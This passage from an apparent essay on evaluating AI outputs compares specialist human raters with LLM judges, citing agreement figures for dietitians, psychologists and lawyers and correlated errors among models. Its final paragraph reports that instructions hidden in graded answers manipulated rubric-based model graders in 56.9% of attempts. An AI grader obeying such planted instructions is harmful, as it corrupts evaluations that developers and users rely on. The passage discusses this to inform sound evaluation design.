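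This arrangement needs enough ratings from enough people in each group. A model of "practitioners" trained on two counsellors' ratings would mostly imitate those two, and even the two Chicago residents flagged aggression at quite different rates. There is some reason to model each person separately instead of treating a group as uniform. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts who share a detailed rubric still apply different thresholds. But individuals are hard to predict. Lin and colleagues' edited models matched each expert's exact score less than 40% of the time.

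Separate models are a poor way to settle factual disputes. If one group thinks two drugs are safe to take together and the other thinks the combination is dangerous, a developer should find out which group is right before giving either view any weight.

### Replacing the specialist with a language model

The cheapest arrangement is to have a language model make the judgement in place of a specialist. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of answers to 25 prompts in its field. LLM judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time. Agreement by chance would be about 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.36 and 0.28.

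The models in that study are now old, but newer ones haven't clearly solved the problem. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave six models the written guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The best score from the four ordinary models ranged from 47.5% on one legal dataset to 86.5% on another, so a model's results on one legal task are a poor guide to its results on the next. Using the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly made no significant difference to accuracy. Letting three models discuss their labels improved accuracy, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when the others were right.

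Yang and colleagues provide a more recent comparison with lawyers. GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels had an average correlation with the lawyers' ranking of 0.38 when both made pairwise choices and 0.20 when both used rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed more closely with the lawyers, with average correlations of 0.61 and 0.24. These averages are imprecise because each task had only three levels to rank, but they give no reason to assume that the stronger model is the better substitute for lawyers.

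Several LLM judges may not be much better than one. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, and the models' answers matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had made independent mistakes at that rate, they would have agreed on about 60% of summaries, but they agreed on 89%. Some of their apparent mistakes must be errors in the human labels, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Even so, the two models seem to rely on many of the same cues, like the generalists who all mistake a guilt trip for warmth. Their lean towards crowdworkers' preferences in Jha's study may be another shared tendency.

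A model trained on human labels for this task did better than any general-purpose judge. Its correlation with the human labels was 0.59, compared with at most 0.50 for the others. A developer with a few thousand specialist ratings might therefore get more from training a dedicated judge than from using a larger model.

LLM judges, unlike specialists, can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in the answers they grade. *SoK* cites research in which such instructions manipulated rubric-based model graders in 56.9% of attempts. A lawyer who found an instruction to award full marks in a brief would ignore it, and would probably trust the rest of the brief less.
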